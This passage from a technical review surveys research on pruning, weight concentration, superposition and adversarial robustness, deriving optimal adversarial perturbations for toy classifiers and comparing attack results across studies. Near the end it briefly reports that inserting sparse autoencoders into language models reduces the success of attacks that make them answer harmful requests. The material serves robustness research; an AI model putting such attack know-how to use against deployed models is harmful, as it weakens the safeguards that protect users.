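Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, tried to explain why pruning first helps and then hurts. They agree that removing weights lowers the Lipschitz constant. But heavy pruning, they argue, also raises the condition number of the weight matrices,

$$\kappa(W)=\frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the matrix can stretch an input.

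A layer that passes on its first input unchanged and multiplies its second by 0.01 has a condition number of 100. It maps the input (0, 1) to (0, 0.01). If an attacker changes the input to (0.1, 1), the output becomes (0.1, 0.01), so a change one tenth the size of the input produces a change ten times the size of the original output.

However, this damage occurs only if the useful information arrives through the weak second input. If it arrives through the first, a 10% change in the input changes the output by only 10%. A high condition number can also be harmless. A unit with no incoming weights makes the condition number infinite under Feng and colleagues' definition, yet deleting that unit wouldn't change the network's answers.

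Their theorem states that

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{L}{\|W\|}\le\kappa(W),$$

and they conclude that the condition number must rise as pruning reduces the size of the weights, $\|W\|$. In the linear case treated by the proof, though, $L$ is never more than $2\|W\|$, so the left side is never more than 1. The condition number is always at least 1. The inequality therefore holds whether or not pruning raises the condition number.

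The experiments are more useful. Feng and colleagues combined pruning with adversarial training and a penalty on large weights, which they intended to keep the condition number low. With a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Weights removed | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| 95% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

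Increasing pruning from 90% to 95% led to a loss of 4.3 percentage points without the penalty and only 0.6 with it, so at least part of the damage from heavy pruning is avoidable. But the penalty acts on the total size of the weights, not on the ratio $\kappa$, so a lower condition number may not be the reason for the smaller loss.

These results compare sparse networks with one another. To support the claim that a sparse network can be more robust than a dense one, Feng and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% with no pruning to 72.8% with 90% of the weights removed. In their main results, however, accuracy was only 57.6% for the same type of network, sparsity and attack. The networks may have had different adversarial training, but the 15-point gap makes the comparison hard to rely on.

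### Why a few dominant units make a network sensitive

Barsbey and colleagues explain the harm more convincingly in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They studied networks in which a few units hold most of the weight, a property they call neuron compressibility, because developers can shrink such networks by deleting the other units.

Suppose an attacker can change every input of a layer by at most $\varepsilon$. A unit's weighted sum changes most if each input moves in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the change is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The layer's operator norm under this limit is therefore the largest such sum among its units:

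$$\|W\|_\infty=\max_i \nu_i,\qquad \nu_i=\sum_j|W_{ij}|.$$

If a layer has four units with absolute sums of 1 each, its operator norm is 1. If the sums are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is still 4, but the operator norm is 3.7. An attacker who changes every input by 0.1 can change each unit in the first case by at most 0.1, but can change the unit with a sum of 3.7 by 0.37.

The general bound starts from the same idea. Let $\rho$ be the share of the total that lies outside the $k$ largest units, and let the $k$-th largest sum be $(1-\beta)$ times the largest. Then

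$$\|W\|_\infty\le\frac{1-\rho}{(1-\beta)\,k}\sum_i\nu_i.$$

With $k=1$, $\beta$ is zero. In the uneven layer, $\rho$ is 0.3/4 = 0.075 and the bound is 0.925 × 4 = 3.7. In the even layer, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the bound is 1. The bound is exact in both cases. Concentrating the same total weight in fewer units makes $\rho$ or $k$ smaller and raises the bound. Differences among the dominant units, measured by $\beta$, raise it further.

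For a deep network, the plain product of the layers' operator norms is too pessimistic, because one layer's most sensitive output need not be the change to which the next layer is most sensitive. The bound therefore includes correction factors for how well the dominant parts of neighbouring layers line up. If $\hat L$ is the resulting bound for all layers before the final classifier, whose weights are $C$, then with two classes

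$$\text{loss under attack}\le\text{ordinary loss}+\varepsilon\,\hat L\,\|C\|_1.$$

A second version of the bound applies when the Euclidean length of the change is limited. In this version, the harm comes from weight matrices that stretch a few directions much more than all others. Developers can compress such matrices by discarding the weak directions.

Both versions are upper bounds, so a high value doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable. In small MNIST networks, the bound was about ten times higher than the measured increase in loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

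### Finding the sensitive directions

To test the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, with a penalty that made it stretch a few directions far more than the rest. They held the overall size of the weights constant, so only the distribution changed. Accuracy under attack dropped sharply as the penalty grew. The adversarial changes also lined up with the network's most sensitive directions, whereas in the ordinary network they were spread over many.

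In one example, PGD settled on the most sensitive direction within six steps. A black-box attack that estimated the gradient from random changes also found the sensitive directions, after about 200 steps. Masked gradients can't explain this result, because the black-box attack didn't use the network's gradients.

The vision transformer mentioned in the section on top-k constraints lost accuracy on unaltered images as well as under attack. A Swin Transformer, another vision model, gives a cleaner comparison. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned it on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer units. Without adversarial training, and with perturbations of up to 2/255, the results were:

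| Strength of the penalty | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Accuracy under attack fell by 30 points, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The same general pattern appeared in ResNet-18 under AutoAttack and Square Attack, so a weak attack probably didn't inflate the uncompressed network's score.

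Concentrated weights also helped attackers find universal adversarial examples, in which a single change fools the network on many different images. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but didn't make universal examples easier to find. This fits the explanation, since a dominant unit is sensitive to the same change whatever the image shows.

The weakness can also carry over to other tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 100 classes of images, then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer on CIFAR-10. The more concentrated the original network's weights were, the less robust the new classifier was.

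In ResNet-18, as an ordinary penalty on the units' weights grew stronger, robustness first rose slightly, because the penalty also made the weights smaller overall, and then fell as the remaining weights became concentrated. Guo and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with pruning, although they removed individual weights.

### What adversarial training repaired

Adversarial training with PGD raised robust accuracy at all levels of weight concentration, but networks with more concentrated weights still had lower robust accuracy, by about the same relative margin as before.

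Training on universal adversarial examples did act on the cause. When Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 this way, its largest units became much more equal in size than they did with ordinary adversarial examples. Universal examples exploit the dominant units on every image, so training against them strongly favors making those units less dominant.

Pruning creates a trade-off between robustness before and after compression. Barsbey and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with evenly distributed weights was the most accurate before pruning, both with and without attack. Its accuracy collapsed when they removed many of its filters, while a network trained to have concentrated weights held up better. That network did not match the unpruned, evenly distributed one at any level of pruning. Retraining after pruning restored accuracy on unaltered images much better than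 accuracy under attack, even when the retraining was adversarial.

Two changes reduced the loss. The first based the number of filters removed from a layer on how much of its total weight would disappear, instead of removing the same share from every layer. The second penalised differences in size among the largest filters during training. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that such measures can remove the danger completely.

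### Scattered zeros and missing units

Setting scattered weights to zero has a different effect from removing whole units. As with sparse principal components, if a unit's weight vector keeps the same Euclidean length, having fewer nonzero weights lowers the sum of their absolute values. At length 1, that sum is 31.6 for a unit with 1,000 equal weights and 2 for a unit with 4, so an attacker who can change every input by the same small amount can change the first unit's weighted sum by almost 16 times as much.

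The bound reflects this. If a layer has $h$ units and each has at most $m$ nonzero weights, then

$$\sum_i\nu_i\le\sqrt{hm}\,\|W\|_F,$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Fewer weights per unit lower the limit, provided that the remaining weights don't grow too much. The benefit applies to limits on each input value and not to limits on the Euclidean length of the change.

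In a small MNIST experiment, Barsbey and colleagues added a penalty that pushes individual weights towards zero. The penalty offset the harm from dominant units under a per-pixel limit on the attack, but not the harm from dominant directions under a Euclidean limit, as the theory predicts.

Extreme pruning can remove whole units by removing all their incoming weights. Removing 90% of a layer's weights at random gives a unit with 100 incoming weights a 0.003% chance of losing all of them. Removing 99% raises that chance to 37%. Real pruning isn't random, but losing whole units could be one reason why robustness falls at extreme sparsity. Guo and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that the network no longer has enough capacity for the task.

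The interpretable transformers of Gao and colleagues mostly have scattered zeros, because every matrix keeps its largest weights wherever they are, and the rule of four weights per unit makes losing whole units less likely. But Gao and colleagues report that many units stop responding during training, so the remaining weights may be concentrated in the others. They have published the models' weights, so anyone can sum the absolute weights of each unit and compare these sums with those in a dense model that predicts text equally well.

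Even a favourable result would only be a hint, because the bounds cover ReLU networks without attention and assume that an attacker changes numbers by small amounts. Someone attacking a language model replaces or adds whole tokens, as in the bracket examples. The 20 Python tasks would allow a more direct test. A tester could search automatically for comments or variable names that change the model's answer but not the correct one, and compare how often this works on sparse and dense models of equal capability.

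## Superposition and adversarial vulnerability

Researchers build sparse networks largely to avoid superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Features in superposition overlap, which makes single units hard to interpret. An attacker may also be able to exploit the overlap, in which case a network without superposition would be easier to understand and harder to fool. Experiments with very small networks support this idea, but the evidence for networks of practical size is indirect and partly contradictory.

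### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the topic of a text. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates or suppresses others, which is called interference.

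Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers $h$ and then tries to restore the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is an adjustable offset.

The simplest case has two features, one hidden number and $W=(1,-1)$, so the two features point in opposite directions. With $b=0$, the input (0.8, 0) gives $h=0.8$, and the network reconstructs it exactly because ReLU changes the −0.8 in the second position to 0. The input (0, 0.8) is also reconstructed exactly. But when both features are active, as in (0.8, 0.8), they cancel to give $h=0$, and the network outputs (0, 0).

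The hidden unit in this example represents one feature when it is positive and another when it is negative. In a large network, a single unit may respond to many unrelated features. Without superposition, each feature can have its own unit, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Rare features and sparse units

This compression works well when features rarely occur together. Two independent features that are each present in half of all inputs occur together in a quarter of them. If each is present in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only 0.01%, so the overlap does almost no harm. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks represented more features as the features became rarer.

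In toy-model studies, "sparse" features are ones that rarely occur in the data. The term can cause confusion because sparse features lead to more superposition, whereas researchers make units or weights sparse in the hope of reducing it. When a toy-model study reports that adversarial vulnerability rises with sparsity, it means that vulnerability rises as features become rarer, which is not evidence against sparse networks.

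### How an attacker can use the overlap

On ordinary inputs, few features are present at once, and a negative offset $b$ can remove the small interference they cause. But an attacker can change many features slightly so that their effects add up.

The first row of $W^\top W$ lists how strongly each input feature affects the first output, before the offset and ReLU. Without superposition, the row is (1, 0, 0, …). Suppose superposition adds 100 entries of 0.1. An attacker who may change every input by 0.01 can then change the first output by 0.01 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.11, eleven times as much as without superposition. If the limit instead applies to the Euclidean length of the change, superposition multiplies the attacker's effect only by the length of the row, $\sqrt{1+100\times0.01}$, or about 1.4.

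The same thing can happen in a classifier. Suppose a network has to report which of four inputs is the largest, but first compresses them into two numbers. It gives classes 1 to 4 the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The score of a class is the inner product of its direction with the compressed input, so

$$z_1=x_1-x_3,\quad z_2=x_2-x_4,\quad z_3=x_3-x_1,\quad z_4=x_4-x_2.$$

The input (1, 0, 0, 0) belongs to class 1, and an attacker wants the network to choose class 2. Lowering the first input and raising the second helps. But raising the third input also lowers the score of class 1, and lowering the fourth raises the score of class 2. The attacker therefore changes all four:

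| Class | Input before | Change | Input after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

This change has a Euclidean length of 0.5 and makes the scores of classes 1 and 2 equal. Going slightly further in the same direction makes the network choose class 2, although the first input is still three times as large as any other. If inputs cannot fall below zero, the attacker leaves the fourth input unchanged and needs a change of length 0.58.

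A network with four dimensions could give each class its own direction, perpendicular to the others. To tie the scores, the attacker would have to lower the first input by 0.5 and raise the second by 0.5, a change of length 0.71. The two inputs would then be equal, so any further step would change the correct answer along with the network's. It would not produce an adversarial example.

### Toy networks under attack

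Elhage and colleagues tested their networks with changes of up to 10% of the average length of an input. Gradient attacks worked poorly when features were very rare, because the ReLU units were inactive, and so passed on no gradient, 99% of the time. To avoid this gradient masking, they derived the best attack on each feature from $W^\top W$ and used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

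Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task much like the four-class example. Each class has one or more inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct answer after every attack and count only attacks that fooled the network without changing it.

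If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_c$ the direction of class $c$, the change of length $\varepsilon$ that best moves an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)}{\|W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)\|_2}.$$

In the example, $w_2-w_1$ is (−1, 1), and multiplying by $W_e^\top$ gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), the pattern in the table. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the changes PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

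The match is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network such as this one, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows the gradient of a closely related loss. The formula also holds without superposition, but the class directions are then perpendicular, so the inputs of all other classes stay unchanged. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found changes that pointed in roughly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

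Removing the compression is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks at each tested limit produced no adversarial examples. In a further experiment, robust accuracy at a limit of 0.2 fell as more classes shared each dimension:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

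Robust accuracy was below 100% even with one class per dimension, presumably because the networks got some inputs wrong before the attack or because the attack changed the correct answer. The number of classes alone cannot explain the decline, since robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with only eight classes in two dimensions.

### Why some attacks transfer

Superposition may explain why an adversarial example made on one network often fools another. If two networks' feature arrangements differ only by a rotation, the inner products between feature directions are the same in both, so the formula gives the same best attack for each.

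The change that brought the first network to a tie can have no effect on a network that arranges the classes differently. Suppose a second network also compresses the four classes into two dimensions, but places class 4 opposite class 1 and class 3 opposite class 2. Its first two scores are $x_1-x_4$ and $x_2-x_3$. The altered input from the table, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), gives scores of 1.00 and 0, the same as the original input.

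These two networks are equally compressed, so the degree of compression doesn't determine which attacks work. Earlier explanations, including Barsbey and colleagues' work on compressibility, link vulnerability to weight matrices that use only a few directions. Stevinson and colleagues present this finding as a refinement of those explanations.

They also found that the training data influences the arrangement, because training tends to prevent interference between features that often occur together. When all inputs were independent, the arrangement differed from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all classes in a ring, so that neighbouring classes often occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

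### Overlapping classes in image classifiers

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the classification step. The weights of the classification step give each class a direction, so they could measure how much these directions overlap without first finding the network's features.

In one example, an attack that changed an image's classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps predict such side effects. If an attack moves an image from class $s$ to class $t$, the score of another class $c$ should change in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes,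 the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

Some of this pattern is bound to occur. With two dimensions, two numbers determine the changes in all ten scores, which leaves little room for any other pattern. The correlation also describes only what an attack does to the scores and doesn't show that overlap makes the attack easier. Accuracy under attack bears on that more directly:

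| Dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Unaltered images | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on images corrupted by blur, noise and the like rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. But the same figures show that removing most of the overlap between classes hardly helped against attack. The earlier layers may still contain plenty of superposition, or the main weakness may be something else.

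They acknowledge that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and superposition may matter most in networks with little capacity.

Overlap can also arise without a deliberately narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions a vision transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The paper doesn't report whether these networks also became easier to fool.

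### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks might reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this and found that adversarial training reduced it, but eliminating it took perturbations as large as 80% of the input's length.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. For adversarial training, they gave ordinary and adversarial inputs equal weight and limited perturbations to 10% of the input's length. When features were equally rare, adversarially trained networks represented fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack than ordinary networks. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about half as large as in the ordinary network.

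Vulnerability didn't depend only on the number of features per dimension. It dropped temporarily when features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because each feature then interferes with only one other. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

Their main attack added a little noise and took a single gradient step, which would be a weak test in a large network. But masked gradients are unlikely to explain why vulnerability rose with superposition in ordinarily trained networks here, because the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had derived mathematically showed the same trend.

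### Dropping weak features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation based on the argument by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the correct answer but that a small perturbation can erase. Adversarial training might make a network drop such features, leaving fewer to pack into the same space.

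To test this, Elimadi created data with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

The set-up makes this outcome very likely. The attacker could change an input by 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 for this data. That is about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the attacker could easily erase or fake such features. Dropping them also added little to the network's reconstruction error. Weak features in a real network may be harder to erase and more useful.

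If the explanation is right, it also weakens the case that superposition causes vulnerability. Training would remove features because an attacker can overwrite them, and superposition would fall as a side effect. The network could then become more robust even if interference had never made it vulnerable.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers must estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They reasoned that an SAE should reconstruct activations less accurately when the network has more features in superposition, since there are more features to capture and more are active at once.

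Gorton and Lewis applied this to versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. With 8, 16 or 32 active SAE features, the reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks. They could think of no other change that would have this effect. But the activations of a robust network might also vary in fewer directions or follow more regular patterns, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

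They also counted active SAE features on altered images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 after a single gradient step. An attack that exploits interference should activate many extra features, so the PGD result fits the theory. But SAEs trained on ordinary activations may need more features to represent unfamiliar ones.

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so their experiment there shows only that adversarial training affects their proxy for it.

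### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can move superposition in either direction. They also used SAEs, but counted "effective features" instead of measuring reconstruction error. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all SAE activation across many inputs, the count is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

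The negated sum is the entropy of the shares. Four features with equal shares count as four effective features. If one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, the count is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units. A value above 1 means that the network represents more effective features than it has units.

In toy models, where the overlaps are known, the SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed from the weights. Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60%. Adding units had the opposite effect to adding classes. Layers with 8 units lost features, while layers with 512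 units gained them even with ten classes.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers ended up with up to four times as many. The gain in late layers disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide. They conclude that a network adds features for defence if it has spare capacity and otherwise has to drop some.

Some results do not fit this rule. With three classes, moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features, and stronger training then reduced it below the starting point. Some networks trained on two classes had fewer effective features than similar networks trained on three. Bereska and colleagues do not explain these patterns.

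### Why the two ResNet-18 studies disagree

The datasets may account for part of the disagreement. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten. According to the capacity rule, the same architecture could easily have room to add features on CIFAR-10 but have to drop some on ImageNet.

The measures also capture different things. In the example above, if the activation shares change from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to four equal shares, the effective count rises from 2.6 to 4, but the overlap between the features may stay the same because their directions need not change. A network could also keep the same effective count but arrange its features so that they interfere less. Reconstruction error has its own weakness, since it depends on how well a particular SAE suits the activations.

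A higher number of effective features does not always mean more superposition. A layer with 512 units could go from 100 to 200 effective features and still have a dimension for each, so such an increase would not contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability.

The choice of inputs may also matter. Bereska and colleagues estimated the effect of training from combined counts for unaltered and adversarial images. In Gorton and Lewis's experiments, adversarial images activated more SAE features, so including them could raise the estimate, although Bereska and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two sets of images.

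Researchers could separate these explanations by applying both measures to the same networks, with the same SAEs and unaltered images. Even if both measures showed a rise in superposition after adversarial training, that wouldn't prove superposition is harmless. The training could improve robustness in some other way that outweighs any harm from superposition.

### An adversarially trained language model

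Elimadi's second study, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), examines how adversarial training affects a language model. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, once normally and several times with PGD. The attack changed the token embeddings rather than the words themselves. It raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust version, compared with 1.64 in the normally trained version.

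An SAE reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error. Elimadi then tested both versions of the model on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Both were more than 99% accurate, but the robust model used 26% fewer SAE features at the relevant words (1,196 instead of 1,612).

Fewer features did not always mean a smaller circuit. Elimadi searched for the smallest set of connections that restored a given share of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a sentence with the names swapped:

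| Performance restored | Connections, normal model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The figures are approximate because the search tried only certain sizes. They suggest that a rough account of the task is no simpler in the robust model, but a nearly complete one is much simpler. Adversarial training also lowered the model's score from 0.67 to 0.44 on a task that requires a later year than the one mentioned, where a score of 0 means no useful information.

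The lower counts fit the capacity rule of Bereska and colleagues, which predicts that a small model trained on general text should lose features. Elimadi measured robustness with the same ten-step attack used in training and with a weaker single-step version. Comparing the two helps to detect gradient masking, but neither attack replaced or added words, so the results provide little evidence about attacks with real text.

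### Sparser saliency maps

Adversarial training also changes a network's saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's score and are usually based on the gradient. These maps look noisy in ordinary networks, but in adversarially trained ones they tend to highlight fewer pixels and follow the outlines of objects.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* gives a mathematical reason why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparse. As the first section explained, when each pixel's change is limited, the damage an attacker can do grows with the sum of the absolute gradients. Training against this attacker therefore acts as a penalty on that sum, which favours setting many gradient entries to zero, like the penalty in sparse coding. Limiting the Euclidean length of the change instead leads to a penalty on the gradient's Euclidean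 length, which shrinks the gradient without favouring zeros.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the training data and the width grow, while the perturbation limit and the weight decay shrink at matching rates, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The integral is the sum of absolute gradients, averaged over the data. The term $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be for a network to compute $f$, and $\alpha$ sets its importance. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the expression is $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, a well-known way to obtain sparse weights. The theorem applies to a method closely related to standard adversarial training.

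Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same effect in deep networks. Even a small perturbation limit, which hardly affected accuracy, made the gradients sparser. The number of entries below a fixed threshold rose, but this count could be misleading because it also rises if all gradients shrink equally. A measure that ignores the gradient's overall size showed the same trend. Neither adversarial training under a Euclidean limit nor weight decay increased sparsity on this measure.

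This last result helps to distinguish sparse saliency maps from superposition. The robust versions of ResNet-18 that Gorton and Lewis studied were trained under a Euclidean limit, and SAEs still reconstructed their activations more accurately. The sparse maps and the more accurate reconstruction therefore probably have different causes. A sparse saliency map shows that a score depends on few pixels, but the network may still represent those pixels with heavily overlapping features.

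### The missing experiment

Most of the evidence from larger networks comes from applying adversarial training and then looking for changes in superposition. To test whether superposition causes vulnerability, researchers would have to deliberately reduce it in a real network and then attack the network. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that they had no way to do this. Bereska and colleagues propose constraining superposition through the architecture, for example with activation functions designed to make units easier to interpret.

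The closest test is by Stevinson and colleagues, who widened the last layer of their vision transformers. This reduced the overlap between classes but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. A fuller test would reduce overlap throughout the network. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues and the sparse language model of Korznikov and colleagues are candidates, since their units are easier to interpret than those of dense models. Neither group has shown how much superposition remains in its models, so a tester would need to measure it first, preferably in more than one way.

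The sparse and dense networks would also need to be equally accurate, and neither should have had adversarial training, which can improve robustness by other means. If ordinary training leaves both with almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit, the tester can compare them at smaller limits or measure the smallest perturbation that fools each one.

Elhage and colleagues encountered gradient masking even in a toy model, so anyone testing a sparse network's robustness should also use attacks that don't rely on that network's gradients, like those that defeated k-WTA and SAP.

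## Sparse autoencoders and language-model attacks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers read a few understandable features from a dense network without retraining it. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted SAEs into six language models, so all later layers had to work from those features. Attacks that make a model answer harmful requests then succeeded much less often. But there are signs that the attacks on the defended models were too weak, and the published tests don't measure how well these models do ordinary tasks. When an SAE is only used to read a model's activations, changing a single word can replace most of its active features.

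### From activations to features and back

Let $h$ be the activation vector that a language model holds for one token after a certain layer. An SAE computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes $z$ from the layer's activations $h$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and most entries are zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct $h$. $z$ is much longer than $h$. In the six models of Saiyed and colleagues, the SAE had between 5 and 28 times as many features as the layer had dimensions.

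A typical training loss, which *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses for an image model, is

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

Sparse coding layers minimise nearly the same expression, but they solve for the best code separately for each input. An SAE learns an encoder that produces the code in one step, which is faster but may miss the best code.

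Two popular variants are the top-k SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest values, and the JumpReLU SAE, which keeps values above a threshold. Both leave the kept values unchanged and set the rest to zero, so a feature can jump from zero to a sizeable value, as in k-WTA.

Suppose $h=(3.0,0.2)$, the SAE has one feature for each of the two numbers, and the encoder subtracts 0.5 from each and sets negative results to zero. The code and the reconstruction are then both (2.5, 0). The SAE has lost the 0.2 and reduced the 3.0 to 2.5.

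These losses don't affect the model if the SAE only reads $h$, because the next layer still receives the original. If the reconstruction replaces $h$, the next layer receives (2.5, 0). An attacker who raises the second number from 0.2 to 0.4 then has no effect on the next layer, and this is one way an inserted SAE could protect a model. Raising the first number by 0.2 still has its full effect.

Replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions also loses useful information, sometimes a lot of it. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that a model for images and text became only slightly less accurate when reconstructions replaced its activations at image tokens. When reconstructions replaced the activations at all tokens, accuracy fell to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

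Standard quality scores can hide such losses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variation in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. Almost all of this variation lay along a single direction, because a few activations were enormous. The SAEs missed 33% of the variation in the other directions.

### Cleaner features and wrong labels

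An early claim that SAE features improve robustness concerns wrong labels in the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained ResNet-18 on images without labels, froze it and trained an SAE on its output. They then trained a linear classifier on either the original features or the SAE's features, after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones. They also tested a network that could produce only non-negative features during its own training, which makes the features sparse without an SAE. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was:

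| Features | ImageNet-100, no wrong labels | ImageNet-100, 50% wrong | ImageNet-100, 90% wrong | CIFAR-100, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% | 35.7% |
| SAE | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% | 39.1% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% | 44.9% |

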